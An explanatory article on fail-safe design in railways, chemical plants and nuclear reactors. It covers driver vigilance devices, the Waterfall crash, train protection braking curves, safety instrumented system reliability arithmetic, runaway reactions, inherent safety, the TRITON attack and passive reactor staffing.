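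The brake still depends on the air in the reservoirs. On a long descent, a driver who applies and releases the brakes repeatedly can use air faster than the compressor replaces it. A parked train loses air over several hours, so crews have to secure it with handbrakes, as the runaway oil train at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec showed in 2013. The rate of loss also matters, much as it did for the valves at Grand Gulf. To keep the brakes from dragging, designers make the valves insensitive to very small leaks, so a slow enough fall in pressure may not apply the brakes at all.

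Crews also have to check that the pipe is open from end to end. If someone leaves a tap closed between two cars, the driver can't empty the pipe behind it, and the brakes there stay off. Even in a properly connected freight train, the drop in pressure can take up to two minutes to reach the last car.

### Checking on the driver

A train's dead-man device is a handle or pedal that cuts the power and applies the brakes when released. This works well if the driver leaves the seat or falls away from the controls, but anything pressing on the pedal can hold it down, whether or not the driver is alert.

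A vigilance device requires a new response from the driver at intervals. In Australia, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* describes a typical cycle, in which the device waits for a set time, shows a light, sounds an alarm and finally brakes the train. Pressing a button restarts the cycle. Newer "task-linked" devices also count normal use of the controls as a response, and "speed-sensitive" ones shorten the cycle at higher speeds.

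| What happens to the driver | Dead-man pedal | Vigilance device |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the seat | Brakes at once | Brakes at the end of the cycle |
| Collapses with a leg on the pedal | May not brake | Brakes at the end of the cycle |
| Is drowsy but presses the button from habit | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Is awake but misreads a signal | Does not brake | Does not brake |

Alertness and attention are factors in nearly half of the cases in which a train passes a red signal, according to Mok's *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (2024). Mok proposes that British trains detect the driver's alertness directly.

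### The Waterfall accident

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara commuter train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver in the front cab and a guard at the rear. The train accelerated at full power down a straight stretch and reached a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h. It overturned, killing the driver and six passengers. The ministry's investigators estimated that the train would overturn on that curve at about 110 km/h. They thought it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart problem, while the train was under full power.

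The Tangara's driver could use either a dead-man pedal or a twist handle. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, because too much or too little pressure would apply the emergency brakes. According to an archive summary by Research Data Australia, the state government's Special Commission of Inquiry concluded in its interim report that the pedal had stayed in this position after the driver collapsed.

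Investigators tested the train's dead-man system after the crash and found that it worked correctly, including the pedal. They also measured the pedal forces on this train and five others. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but holding it there took only 39 to 54 newtons, about the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms. Like the relay in the track circuit, the pedal took less to hold than to engage, but here that difference made the system less safe.

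The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. To test whether his legs could have held the pedal down, the investigators put police volunteers of similar height and weight in a simulator and had them pretend to be unconscious. A person of more than 110 kilograms with both feet well forward could hold the pedal in position without trying. A leg could also hold it if the foot or knee was stuck under part of the cab. The team repeated some of the tests in the non-driving cab of a moving train and got matching results. An unconscious person could also keep the twist handle in position, but not consistently.

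The railway had known about this weakness for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor at the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, reported that the weight of his legs could hold the pedal. The manufacturer first said it could not reproduce the problem, then accepted in 1991 that a driver heavier than 115 kilograms could theoretically hold the pedal this way. A brake expert named Anderson told the inquiry that he had warned of the danger in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a vigilance device. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that covered the hearings, reported that a rail committee had dismissed the proposal because it expected the train's motion to shake an unconscious driver's foot loose. The tests on the moving train contradict that assumption.

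Some drivers had also deliberately defeated the pedal. Investigators heard that drivers wedged the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal, and found wear marks consistent with this in all 29 cars they sampled at random. They found no evidence that the Waterfall driver had done so that day. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the dead-man system, which may be one reason for the practice. Routine inspections would not have revealed either problem. Every 90 days, an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, but nobody had to check whether it would release under a limp leg.

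Tangara trains had no vigilance device. The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and the investigators concluded that a task-linked, speed-sensitive device like the one on some intercity trains could have braked it in time. The device would have needed to slow the train by at least 10 km/h, which takes about four seconds on level track at a deceleration of 0.7 m/s². An older device might have been too slow, because only the task-linked, speed-sensitive kind could finish a cycle in under a minute. The investigators also warned that on another stretch of line a train could overturn before even the quickest device had acted.

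The guard was the other safeguard against an incapacitated driver, and he could have applied the emergency brakes. He told investigators that he realized something was wrong only when the train didn't brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. The State Rail Authority in effect relied on him to notice the danger and decide to stop the train, but it had not trained him to recognize a speeding train or to know when to intervene. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers, and he was probably very tired.

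The signalling worked well. The overturned cars interfered with the track circuits on the opposite line, which turned a signal red and held a train with about 800 passengers roughly 4 kilometres away. Staff then responded badly. Controllers were slow to realize there had been an accident, and electrical staff, following the normal procedure for a power cut, tried to restore current to the fallen overhead wires while passengers were climbing out of the wreckage.

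The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), published by Australia's rail safety regulator (ONRSR), records the government's response that nearly all of Sydney's passenger trains already had at least two. But the defences listed included train stops, trackside arms that trip a train's brakes if it passes a red signal. They don't react to a train that takes a curve too fast, so a train could have two defences and still have the kind of accident that happened at Waterfall.

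### Automatic train protection

Drivers were traditionally responsible for stopping at red signals. In the twentieth century, railways added devices that warned the driver, and later ones that could apply the brakes, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. British trains still passed signals at danger 596 times in 1999/2000, down from 771 in 1994/95, although fewer than one such incident every two years led to a fatal accident.

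Automatic train protection checks what the train is doing instead of what the driver is doing. The equipment on the train knows the distance to the next red signal or lower speed limit. From this it calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still slow down in time:

maximum speed = √(target speed² + 2 × deceleration × distance).

If the train is going faster than the curve allows, the system brakes it, whether the driver is unconscious, distracted or mistaken. For a complete stop, the target speed is zero, and the formula becomes

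stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

A train travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and braking at 0.7 m/s² takes 57 seconds and about 1,140 metres to stop. If the brakes take three seconds to come on, it travels another 120 metres. A driver often can't see that far ahead, so the warning has to come from an earlier signal or from equipment in the cab.

Sydney's system uses balises, electronic beacons between the rails that send data to passing trains. A fixed balise always sends the same message, such as a permanent speed limit. A controlled balise is connected to the signalling and can send a different limit for each route. The system is level 1 of the European Train Control System, and it works alongside ordinary coloured lineside signals. At level 2, a computer on the train receives permission to proceed, so the railway no longer needs those signals (ITSR, *Waterfall Report 25*,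 2011).

The Special Commission recommended level 2 for Sydney in 2005. ONRSR's *Report No 40 Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Incident* (2020) records that the recommendation was still open in March 2020. The state agency Transport for NSW was installing level 1 instead, and in October 2019 it dropped plans to protect high-risk turnouts, where trains cross to another track. It had just finished a risk assessment that called for protection at one of them, near Blacktown, at a cost of just over A$500,000.

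On 21 April 2024, a passenger train took that turnout at 101 km/h, where the limit was 25 km/h. ATSB's *Train overspeed by run 805K through BN 318 turnout, Blacktown* (2026), the official investigation report, explains that the driver rarely used this turnout and expected to continue straight on. The train passed a series of warning signals without braking. At the last one, the driver pressed a button to acknowledge the vigilance device, which restarted the device's cycle. The jolt at the turnout threw the driver off the seat and the dead-man pedal, and the emergency brakes came on. The train stayed upright, though investigators calculated that it would have derailed at just over 115 km/h.

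Both devices in the cab worked as designed, but neither could detect that an awake driver had misread the route. A system that enforced a braking curve could have detected that the train was going too fast for the turnout. The train passed the last signal at 106 km/h and reached the turnout seven seconds later, so the signal was about 200 metres before the turnout. At a braking rate of 0.7 m/s², a train that must slow to 6.9 m/s by the turnout can pass the signal at no more than √(6.9² + 2 × 0.7 × 200) = 18 m/s, or about 65 km/h. The system would therefore already have been braking the train when it passed the signal. The turnout had fixed balises, but they could not supply one limit for the straight route and another for the turnout.

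The Blacktown incident was one of a series of similar incidents in western Sydney between October 2023 and March 2025, according to ONRSR's *Automatic Train Protection* (2025). Sydney Trains, which operates the network, has since lowered speed limits around high-risk turnouts, and Transport for NSW has agreed to pay for automatic protection there.

Automatic protection remains useful when a computer drives the train. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, warns that failures in automated driving functions could cause accidents with multiple deaths. It treats train protection as a separate technical system that guards against some of these failures. The two systems should be separate so that a fault in the driving software does not also disable the equipment that checks the train's speed.

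A braking curve also assumes that the wheels can grip the rails. If wet leaves cut the achievable deceleration from 0.7 to 0.35 m/s², the stopping distance from 40 m/s doubles to about 2,290 metres. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, a train overshot its stopping point and collided with another, killing one passenger. The *Annual Report for 2025* from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch attributes the accident to slippery rails, the train's approach speed and the failure of its sanding systems, which drop sand to improve grip. The driver could have prevented the collision with a manual sander but did not think to use it, according to The Independent's *Final report released on cause of fatal Wales train crash* (2026).

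### What stopping costs

A stopped train needs no lift or steering, and the track circuit it occupies keeps the signal behind it at red. It can usually stand there for hours, although passengers may need heat, air and eventually a way out. Engineers can therefore design signals to show red after almost any signalling fault, before anyone has worked out what went wrong.

Stopping trains whenever something fails causes delays, because one red signal can hold up many trains. *Record 57,000 signal failures on our railways* (Davis, 2025) reports official British figures of almost 57,000 signalling faults in a year, which caused almost 23,000 hours of delay and affected 192,647 trains. That is about 24 minutes per fault, or 7 minutes per affected train. The figures don't separate right-side from wrong-side failures, so they don't show how often the dangerous wrong-side failures occur.

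Automatic protection can also slow trains that have nothing wrong with them. If the system assumes a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² but the brakes can achieve 1.0 m/s², a train at 40 m/s has to start braking about 340 metres earlier than necessary. Transport for NSW's stated reasons for reviewing its project in 2019 included the loss of capacity from slower trains, budget limits and the prospect that level 2 would make the equipment redundant.

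Delay also puts pressure on staff to get trains moving again, and the protection then depends on them. At Glenbrook, west of Sydney, a signal failed in December 1999 and showed red, as it should. The signaller authorized a long-distance train and later a commuter train to pass it. The commuter train ran into the back of the long-distance train, and seven passengers died.

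## How does a chemical plant reach a safe state without its operators?

Many chemical plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of instruments used only to shut the process down when a measurement passes a dangerous limit. Like a track circuit, it usually moves to its safe state when it loses power. But it may go for years without having to act, so a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. Engineers use simple arithmetic to estimate how likely that is. The system also helps only if shutting down makes the process safe. Some chemical reactions keep getting hotter after a shutdown, and in those cases designers may have to change the process itself.

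### Sensor, logic and valve

IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, defines a safety instrumented system as any combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements, according to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*. The sensor measures a condition such as pressure, the logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and the final element, usually a valve, acts on the process.

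Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides on reliability, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use a storage tank as an example. The plant's normal control system measures the level and adjusts a valve to control how fast the tank fills. If that valve opens when it shouldn't, the tank can overflow. The safety system has its own level transmitter, logic solver and shutdown valve so that it can stop the filling whatever the normal controls are doing.

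Some designs do not separate safety protection from the normal controls. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a bulletin from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a petrol spill from equipment that captures fuel vapour. The overfill protection was not independent of the normal control system, so the two failed together. Separation would matter just as much if AI software were adjusting the normal controls.

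Schneider Electric's *What is a safety instrumented system?* (2024) describes the usual wiring, "de-energize to trip". The system, which Schneider sells, keeps its outputs powered while the process is running normally and cuts the power to trip. A blown fuse or a broken wire also cuts the power, so a spring shuts the valve just as it would in a trip.

This wiring does not help with faults that leave the power on. A shutdown valve can seize open, or a transmitter can keep sending a normal reading while the tank fills. Automatic checks catch some of these faults almost immediately. Engineers call the rest dangerous undetected failures, because staff discover them only in a test or a real emergency.

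### The chance of failure on demand

Suppose a channel, which is one set of protective equipment, develops dangerous undetected failures at a rate λ, and staff test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about λT just before the next test. A demand, meaning an emergency in which the channel has to act, could come at any time, so engineers use the average:

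average probability of failure on demand = λT/2.

The exact chance that the channel has failed after t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), and the straight line λt is a good approximation as long as λT is small. If λ is 2 × 10^-6 per hour and staff test the channel once a year (8,760 hours), λT is 0.0175 and the average chance of failure is 0.0088. The channel would fail in roughly one emergency out of 114 and, on average, be unable to act for 77 hours a year without anyone knowing.

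Staff rarely see such failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with this failure rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A plant with 25 of these components would average about one failed test every two years. Testing every two years instead of every year would double the chance of failure on demand, but a manager who sees a long run of passes could easily conclude that the tests are a waste of money.

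The standards group safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets these out as follows for equipment that acts only on demand.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
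| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example's failure probability of 0.0088 is just within the range for SIL 2. But the level applies to the whole safety function, so the failure probabilities of the sensor, logic solver and valve add up. If the probability is 0.0088 each for the sensor and valve and 0.001 for the logic solver, the total is about 0.019, which is only SIL 1.

HSE rates human operators on the same scale. Engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, but no lower. On these figures, the complete function in the example fails about a fifth as often as a typical operator, but more often than an operator under the best conditions. The comparison is rough because the human figures are round numbers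 for use in calculations.

It also assumes that the yearly test finds every fault. After the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that certain details of installation and testing were critical to whether the overfill protection worked.

### What a second channel adds

Suppose the plant has two shutdown valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow. If they fail independently, the average chance that both have failed is (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 1/86 of the chance with one valve. This is a third higher than the square of the single-valve figure because staff test both valves at the same time, so both are most likely to be faulty late in the year.

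In practice, as with double switching on railways, the two often share causes of failure, such as faulty seals, salty air or a technician who uses the wrong grease. Engineers write β for the share of failures that affect all channels at once, which changes the formula to

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

If β is 10%, the chance of failure is 0.00096. The second valve then reduces the chance of failure by a factor of about 9 instead of 86, and shared causes account for over 90% of what remains. A third identical valve would lower the figure only to 0.00088. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) shows that the formulas in IEC 61508, the more general standard for safety equipment, also include terms for shared causes.

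Figures for β in the oil and gas industry used to come mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. It suggests a β of 12% for shutdown valves, where the industry's handbook gave 5%, and 15% for process transmitters, where the handbook gave 6%. In the two-valve example, raising β from 5% to 12% raises the probability of failure on demand from 0.00053 to 0.0011, which lowers the pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

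Shared failures varied widely between the six installations, and some had none for certain equipment. An average β may therefore be quite wrong for a given plant. The study traced shared failures to design, surroundings such as a corrosive climate, and operation and maintenance. This suggests that using valves of different makes, or having different technicians maintain them, may be more useful than adding another identical valve.

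Repairs can also cancel out the gain. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels with half the failure rate used here and a repair time of one month. Keeping the plant running while staff disconnect both channels to repair one adds 0.00146 to the average chance of failure, about 57 times the contribution from independent hidden failures. Disconnecting only the faulty channel adds far less, and stopping the process during the repair adds nothing.

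### Voting and spurious trips

A second channel also doubles the rate of needless shutdowns, or spurious trips, because either valve can stop the flow by mistake. A plant can avoid this by requiring both channels to agree before it trips, but then a hidden fault in either one disables the protection.

Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise in which the plant has three transmitters and trips when any two show that the limit has been passed. The table compares the arrangements using formulas from Lundteigen and Rausand and from Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020). In the calculations, β is 10%, and each transmitter has the same rate of dangerous failures as before and sends a false trip signal once every 20 years on average, which staff correct within a day.

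| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 0.0088 | 20 years |
| Two, either can trip | 0.0010 | 10 years |
| Two, both must agree | 0.0175 | 200 years |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.0011 | 200 years |

Three transmitters with voting are almost as dependable in an emergency as two that can each trip the plant, and they cause a twentieth as many spurious trips, but the plant must buy and maintain a third transmitter. Reactors commonly use a two-out-of-four arrangement. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand show that this arrangement works even after two sensors have failed dangerously, and that a single false signal does not trip it.

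Voting can't remove false alarms that all the sensors share. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors that mistake reflected sunlight for a fire or respond to a welder's flame. Two detectors facing the same welder will probably both raise the alarm.

IEC 61508 classes spurious trips as safe failures, but they can create hazards. Ye points out that operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently, and that people must investigate each unnecessary shutdown and restart the plant, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Shutdowns and restarts also strain the equipment. Some spurious actions are immediately dangerous, such as closing the outlet of a vessel that is still filling. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function, but Ye notes that neither standard provides a formula for calculating it.

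### When stopping leaves the danger inside

In a batch reactor, workers load all the ingredients into a vessel and let them react. If the reaction gives off heat, cooling water has to carry it away. Control can be lost abruptly because, according to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, heat removal increases linearly as the mixture warms, while heat production increases exponentially. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, the mixture heats up faster and faster, which chemists call a thermal runaway.

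If the cooling fails early in such a batch, closing the valves won't help, because all the ingredients are already in the vessel. Cutting the power may make things worse by stopping the stirrer and the cooling pumps. A large vessel has little surface for its volume, so it loses little heat to its surroundings and behaves much like an insulated flask, as Industria Química explains. Almost all the remaining heat of reaction then goes into the mixture, and the peak temperature is

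peak temperature = process temperature + unreacted share × full temperature rise.

The full temperature rise is the heat that the complete reaction releases, divided by the mixture's heat capacity. If each kilogram releases 400 kilojoules and needs 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the rise is 200°C. A batch that loses its cooling at 80°C, before anything has reacted, could reach 280°C. Techniques de l'Ingénieur warns that such a peak can set off a second reaction, for example the product decomposing. The second reaction can release more heat, and often gas that can burst the vessel.

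For dealing with a runaway after it has started, HSE lists pressure relief, emergency cooling, quenching the mixture, chemicals that inhibit the reaction, and containment. Designers also have to consider how much time there is to act. Chemists test samples in well-insulated instruments to measure how long a runaway takes to reach its fastest point. This is related to coping time, since it is roughly how long people or machines have to intervene. Other equipment can be dangerous after a shutdown too. HSE gives the example of a powder drier, whose lining can stay hot for a long time, so leftover powder may begin to decompose after the drier has stopped.

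A better solution is often to change the process so that the vessel never contains much unreacted material. In a semi-batch reactor, workers load one ingredient at the start and feed in the other slowly, so that most of it reacts as it arrives. As a rough guide, if the feed is steady and the reaction is fast compared with the feeding time,

unreacted share = reaction time constant ÷ feeding time.

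The time constant is how long it takes for about 63% of the material present to react. If this is 45 minutes and feeding takes five hours, about 15% of the fed ingredient is unreacted at any time. If the cooling fails, the temperature now peaks at 80 + 0.15 × 200 = 110°C. A spring can close the feed valve when the power, the cooling or the stirrer fails, and heat production stops once the remaining 15% has reacted. Closing the valve on loss of power is now safe for this process, because what is left in the vessel can no longer do serious harm by itself.

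Whether 110°C is low enough depends on the chemicals. It is low enough for a mixture that starts to decompose at 150°C, but not for one that starts at 100°C. *Synthesis of 4-chloro-3-nitrobenzotrifluoride* explains that the Swiss chemist Francis Stoessel sorted processes into five classes by ranking the process temperature, the peak temperature after a cooling failure, the boiling point and the temperature at which dangerous decomposition can begin.

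Too much cooling can also make a semi-batch reactor dangerous. *Thermally safe operation of a cooled semi-batch reactor* describes how slight overcooling can let unreacted material build up and later overheat the vessel. Suppose the mixture in the example is at 60°C instead of 80°C, and the reaction runs at a quarter of its former speed. The time constant becomes three hours, and about 49% of the ingredient is unreacted when the feeding ends. This figure allows for the gradual build-up, because the reaction is now too slow for the rough formula. If the cooling then fails, the temperature could reach about 157°C, which is higher than the peak for the 80°C batch.

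In 1996, workers at a British dye factory correctly stopped feeding a reactor when it overheated, but then restarted the feed when the mixture was too cold. The University of Michigan's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2021) describes how they fed an acid by hand into a 2.3 cubic metre reactor over about five hours, at 30 to 40°C. They had made hundreds of batches without trouble. This time the batch reached almost 50°C early in the feed, so they stopped feeding, cooled it to 25°C and started again. By the end of the feed, so much unreacted acid had built up that the cooling could not cope, and AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* records that the reactor exploded. A semi-batch reactor therefore needs a trip that blocks the feed when the mixture is too cold as well as when it is too hot.

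A company can also undo the safer design. JRC's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes an American accident in which managers had switched from semi-batch to full batch production and made the batches larger, without following the company's procedure for reviewing changes. The reactor lacked adequate cooling, emergency shutdown and venting. The company's research unit had recommended tests and safety devices in 1989, but the production site adopted none of them.

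### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

Trevor Kletz, whose wording the IAEA borrowed for its definition of inherent safety, was a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he argued that companies should remove hazards where they can instead of managing them with safety systems and procedures (*Chemical Engineering Progress*, 2012). A 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, had prompted the idea. It went against the thinking of the time, which centred on safety devices, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (2012).

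The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists four methods: substituting a less dangerous material, using less of it, using it under milder conditions, and making the plant simpler. In an early example, Alfred Nobel made dynamite by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material, which made it safer to handle. A semi-batch reactor applies the second method to unreacted material. It may use the same total amount of chemicals as a full batch, but much less can react at once.

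The Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India, gave Kletz's argument much more weight. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, an intermediate that it made on the way to its final product. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* explains that the storage was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tonnes from a tank. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of such intermediates. A plant that keeps no stock doesn't need transmitters, yearly tests or trained operators to contain it. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, makes the same case against what he calls "bolt-on" protection, which can fail.

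This approach may just move the hazard. A company that stops storing a dangerous chemical may need more deliveries, or may buy the chemical from a supplier who stores it elsewhere. Suppose a plant replaces a 90-tonne rail tank of chlorine with 90 one-tonne cylinders, and each connection has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing the container's contents. The expected loss is 9 kilograms of chlorine in either case. The largest possible leak from one container falls from 90 tonnes to one, but a leak of some size is about 90 times as likely. Much of the risk has moved from the neighbours to the workers who connect the cylinders, and safety now depends more on their skill.

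The smaller containers may still be the better choice, because a 90-tonne cloud could reach a whole town. But the company has to count the risks on the road and at the supplier's site before it calls the change safer. The objection is much weaker for the semi-batch reactor, whose main drawbacks are a slower process and the need to keep the temperature between an upper and a lower limit, and for Bhopal's tank, which the plant could have operated without.

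### The 2017 attack on a safety system

The formulas for failure on demand describe equipment that wears out, sticks or gets damaged by accident. But in 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) identifies the malware as TRITON, and Giles (2019) reports that it let them take over the systems that were the plant's last line of defence.

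On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the Petro Rabigh complex offline, according to E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019). Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. E&E News describes the shutdown as a last attempt to prevent a gas release and an explosion, but Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* says that another safety system detected a change in the controllers' code and began the shutdown. The second explanation better fits the normal readings in the control room. In both accounts, the safety systems moved part of the plant to a safe state before the staff understood what was wrong.

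An attacker can violate the assumptions behind these reliability calculations. λ is the rate of random failures, but an attacker can choose when to disable the protection and could create an emergency at the same moment. β is the share of failures that affect every channel, and if the channels run the same software, one attack might disable them all, in which case two-out-of-three voting is little better than a single channel. A spring-loaded relief valve or a rupture disc has no software to alter, and a smaller stock of chemicals limits the harm if everything else fails.

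The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, before the attack, introduced a requirement for companies to assess the security risks to their safety systems and design the systems to withstand them. HSE treats the standard as good practice in Britain and reminds companies of their legal duty to keep such systems working. A security assessment needs people who understand both the chemical process and its computer networks, and they have to repeat it as new weaknesses are found, even if the equipment has not changed.

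## Has passive safety let reactors run with fewer or less trained operators?

US regulators have accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one control room, partly because the reactors can cool themselves. A rule that took effect in April 2026 also creates a simpler kind of operator licence for plants that need no human action to control an accident. Both follow an argument from the early 1980s that reactors could rely on physics for much of what the nuclear industry was asking of its operators.

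### Weinberg's argument

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made this argument after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In *The Second Nuclear Era*, Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues (1984) considered existing reactors safe only if safety equipment and operators responded properly in an emergency.

They traced this weakness to the water-cooled reactor's origins in submarines. A submarine needs a compact reactor, but a compact reactor has little material to absorb heat. If a large pressurized water reactor lost its cooling, its water would warm by about 30°C a minute even after a scram. Backup systems therefore have to start within minutes, and the staff have little time to work out what is happening. A reactor with a much larger heat capacity would give the staff more time.

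"Not all operators of nuclear power plants are equally competent," Weinberg's group wrote, and electricity companies in countries with a weaker technological tradition could not put the same resources into running them. A reactor that demanded less of its operators, builders and regulators could work in many more places. It would also depend less on everyone learning in time from incidents at other plants. The operators at Three Mile Island had not known that very similar incidents had already happened at three other American plants.

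### PIUS, a reactor in a pool of boron

The group's main example was PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety), a pressurized water reactor that the Swedish company ASEA-ATOM began designing in 1979. The core sat near the bottom of a tall concrete vessel filled with a pool of cool water, which contained enough dissolved boron to stop the chain reaction. The hot water that flowed through the core contained much less boron. Openings above and below the core connected it to the pool without valves. In each opening, a set of narrow tubes called a density lock kept the hot water resting on the colder, denser water.

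While the pumps ran at the right speed, they balanced the tendency of the hot water to rise, and the pool water stayed out. If the pumps stopped, the hot water rose and drew pool water into the core from below. The boron ended the chain reaction, and the circulating water carried away the decay heat. Water in the pool, at 50°C, was about 220 kilograms per cubic metre denser than water in the loop, at 270°C. Over the 30-metre height of the hot column, this gives a pressure difference of

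220 × 9.81 × 30 = about 65,000 pascals, or 0.6 atmospheres.

This equals the weight of more than 6 metres of water, whereas natural circulation in EBR-II had a driving head of 15 centimetres of sodium.

The later version of PIUS would have generated 640 megawatts of electricity and could have cooled its core for about a week by evaporating water from a 3,000-cubic-metre pool. The decay-heat approximation supports the one-week figure. A reactor of that size produces roughly 2,000 megawatts of heat at full power, and its decay heat over a week would boil away about 2,000 tonnes of water, or two-thirds of the pool.

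In *Towards intrinsically safe light-water reactors* (1983), Hannerz promised safety that did not depend on "error-prone human intervention". The designers also wanted to keep people from causing harm, so a huge plug would cover the vessel. The special tools for moving it would be stored elsewhere and take at least two days to assemble. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) lists insensitivity to human error and to malicious acts among the features the designers claimed.

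PIUS would still have needed operators to produce electricity. *PIUS* (1990), a brochure the company published under its later name, ABB Atom, explains that the control systems' main task was to keep the reactor running, because the core protected itself. If someone set the pump speed badly wrong, borated water would enter and shut the reactor down. The company would lose electricity production until the staff removed the boron from the loop and restarted the reactor.

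Nobody built a PIUS power plant. Weinberg and colleagues were mainly concerned about whether the boundaries between hot and cold water would stay stable, what the concrete vessel would cost, and how workers would maintain equipment through deep water. The computer model of the boundaries was complicated and possibly wrong. The group wanted a prototype of about 100 megawatts, which would cost around $500 million, and thought a demonstration plant would take 12 years in the United States.

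There was also little demand. Sweden had decided to phase out nuclear power, and American companies had ordered no new reactors since 1978. The NRC began a preliminary review of PIUS in 1991 but gave it lower priority than three other designs, which had firmer schedules. Taylor (1994), in *Closeout and Status of the PIUS Preapplication Review*, reported that the agency had completed only a limited part of the review and would do no more until the company applied for certification. An early analysis had criticized the passive shutdown system for lacking redundancy and diversity, but the designers were already adding both. The NRC was also willing to consider a reactor without control rods if the company could show that it was equally safe. The project therefore more likely failed because it had no customer to pay for a prototype than because of a safety flaw.

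### Three operators for twelve NuScale reactors

NuScale, an American company, designed a small pressurized water reactor that uses natural circulation even in normal operation. Up to twelve of these reactors, called modules, share a building and sit in a large pool of borated water. Each produces up to 60 megawatts of electricity.

American staffing rules set minimum crews only for control rooms with one or two reactors. They also require a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would mean up to twelve people at such a plant. In 2015, NuScale proposed six operators for all twelve modules, and the NRC later found this acceptable. In 2020, the company asked for three: one reactor operator and two senior reactor operators, who hold a higher licence. NRC staff accepted this plan in May 2021, and NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021) reproduces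 the decision.

The reduction is smaller when measured by electricity. Twelve modules produce 720 megawatts, or 240 per operator. The ordinary rules require at least four licensed operators for a single running reactor, so a 1,000-megawatt plant with the minimum crew produces 250 megawatts per operator. The plan lets a group of small reactors match the staffing of one large reactor, which matters to NuScale because one operator per module would be very expensive.

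NuScale tested both crew sizes in a simulator, and the second trial used a replica of the control room for twelve modules. Its scenarios included accidents the plant is designed to withstand, more severe accidents, and events that affected several modules at once. The company measured the crews' performance and workload, and whether they understood the state of the plant. The NRC staff wanted to know whether three people could manage the most demanding tasks while doing several things at once. The staff audited the proposal and sent the company 15 questions before accepting it.

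These trials tested smaller crews, not less trained ones. They are reasonable evidence that three qualified people can handle an accident with a heavy workload. But a simulator reproduces only the behaviour its designers built into it, so a crew can't practise for a hazard the analysts missed.

NuScale also wanted to drop the shift technical advisor. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required every plant to have one on duty by January 1980. The advisor needed an engineering degree or equivalent and special training in accidents. The agency at first saw a separate advisor as temporary, until the regular crews were better qualified, and in 1985 it said it preferred to have a senior operator also serve as the advisor. It continued to support the position in later policy statements.

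NuScale gave three reasons for dropping the advisor, according to an NRC staff paper: better control room displays, less reliance on operator action, and higher qualifications for shift managers and senior operators. Only the second reason comes from passive safety. The third depends on the remaining operators knowing much of what the advisor knew. The NRC says the shift manager and crew take over the advisor's functions under the plan, so they still need most of the advisor's skills.

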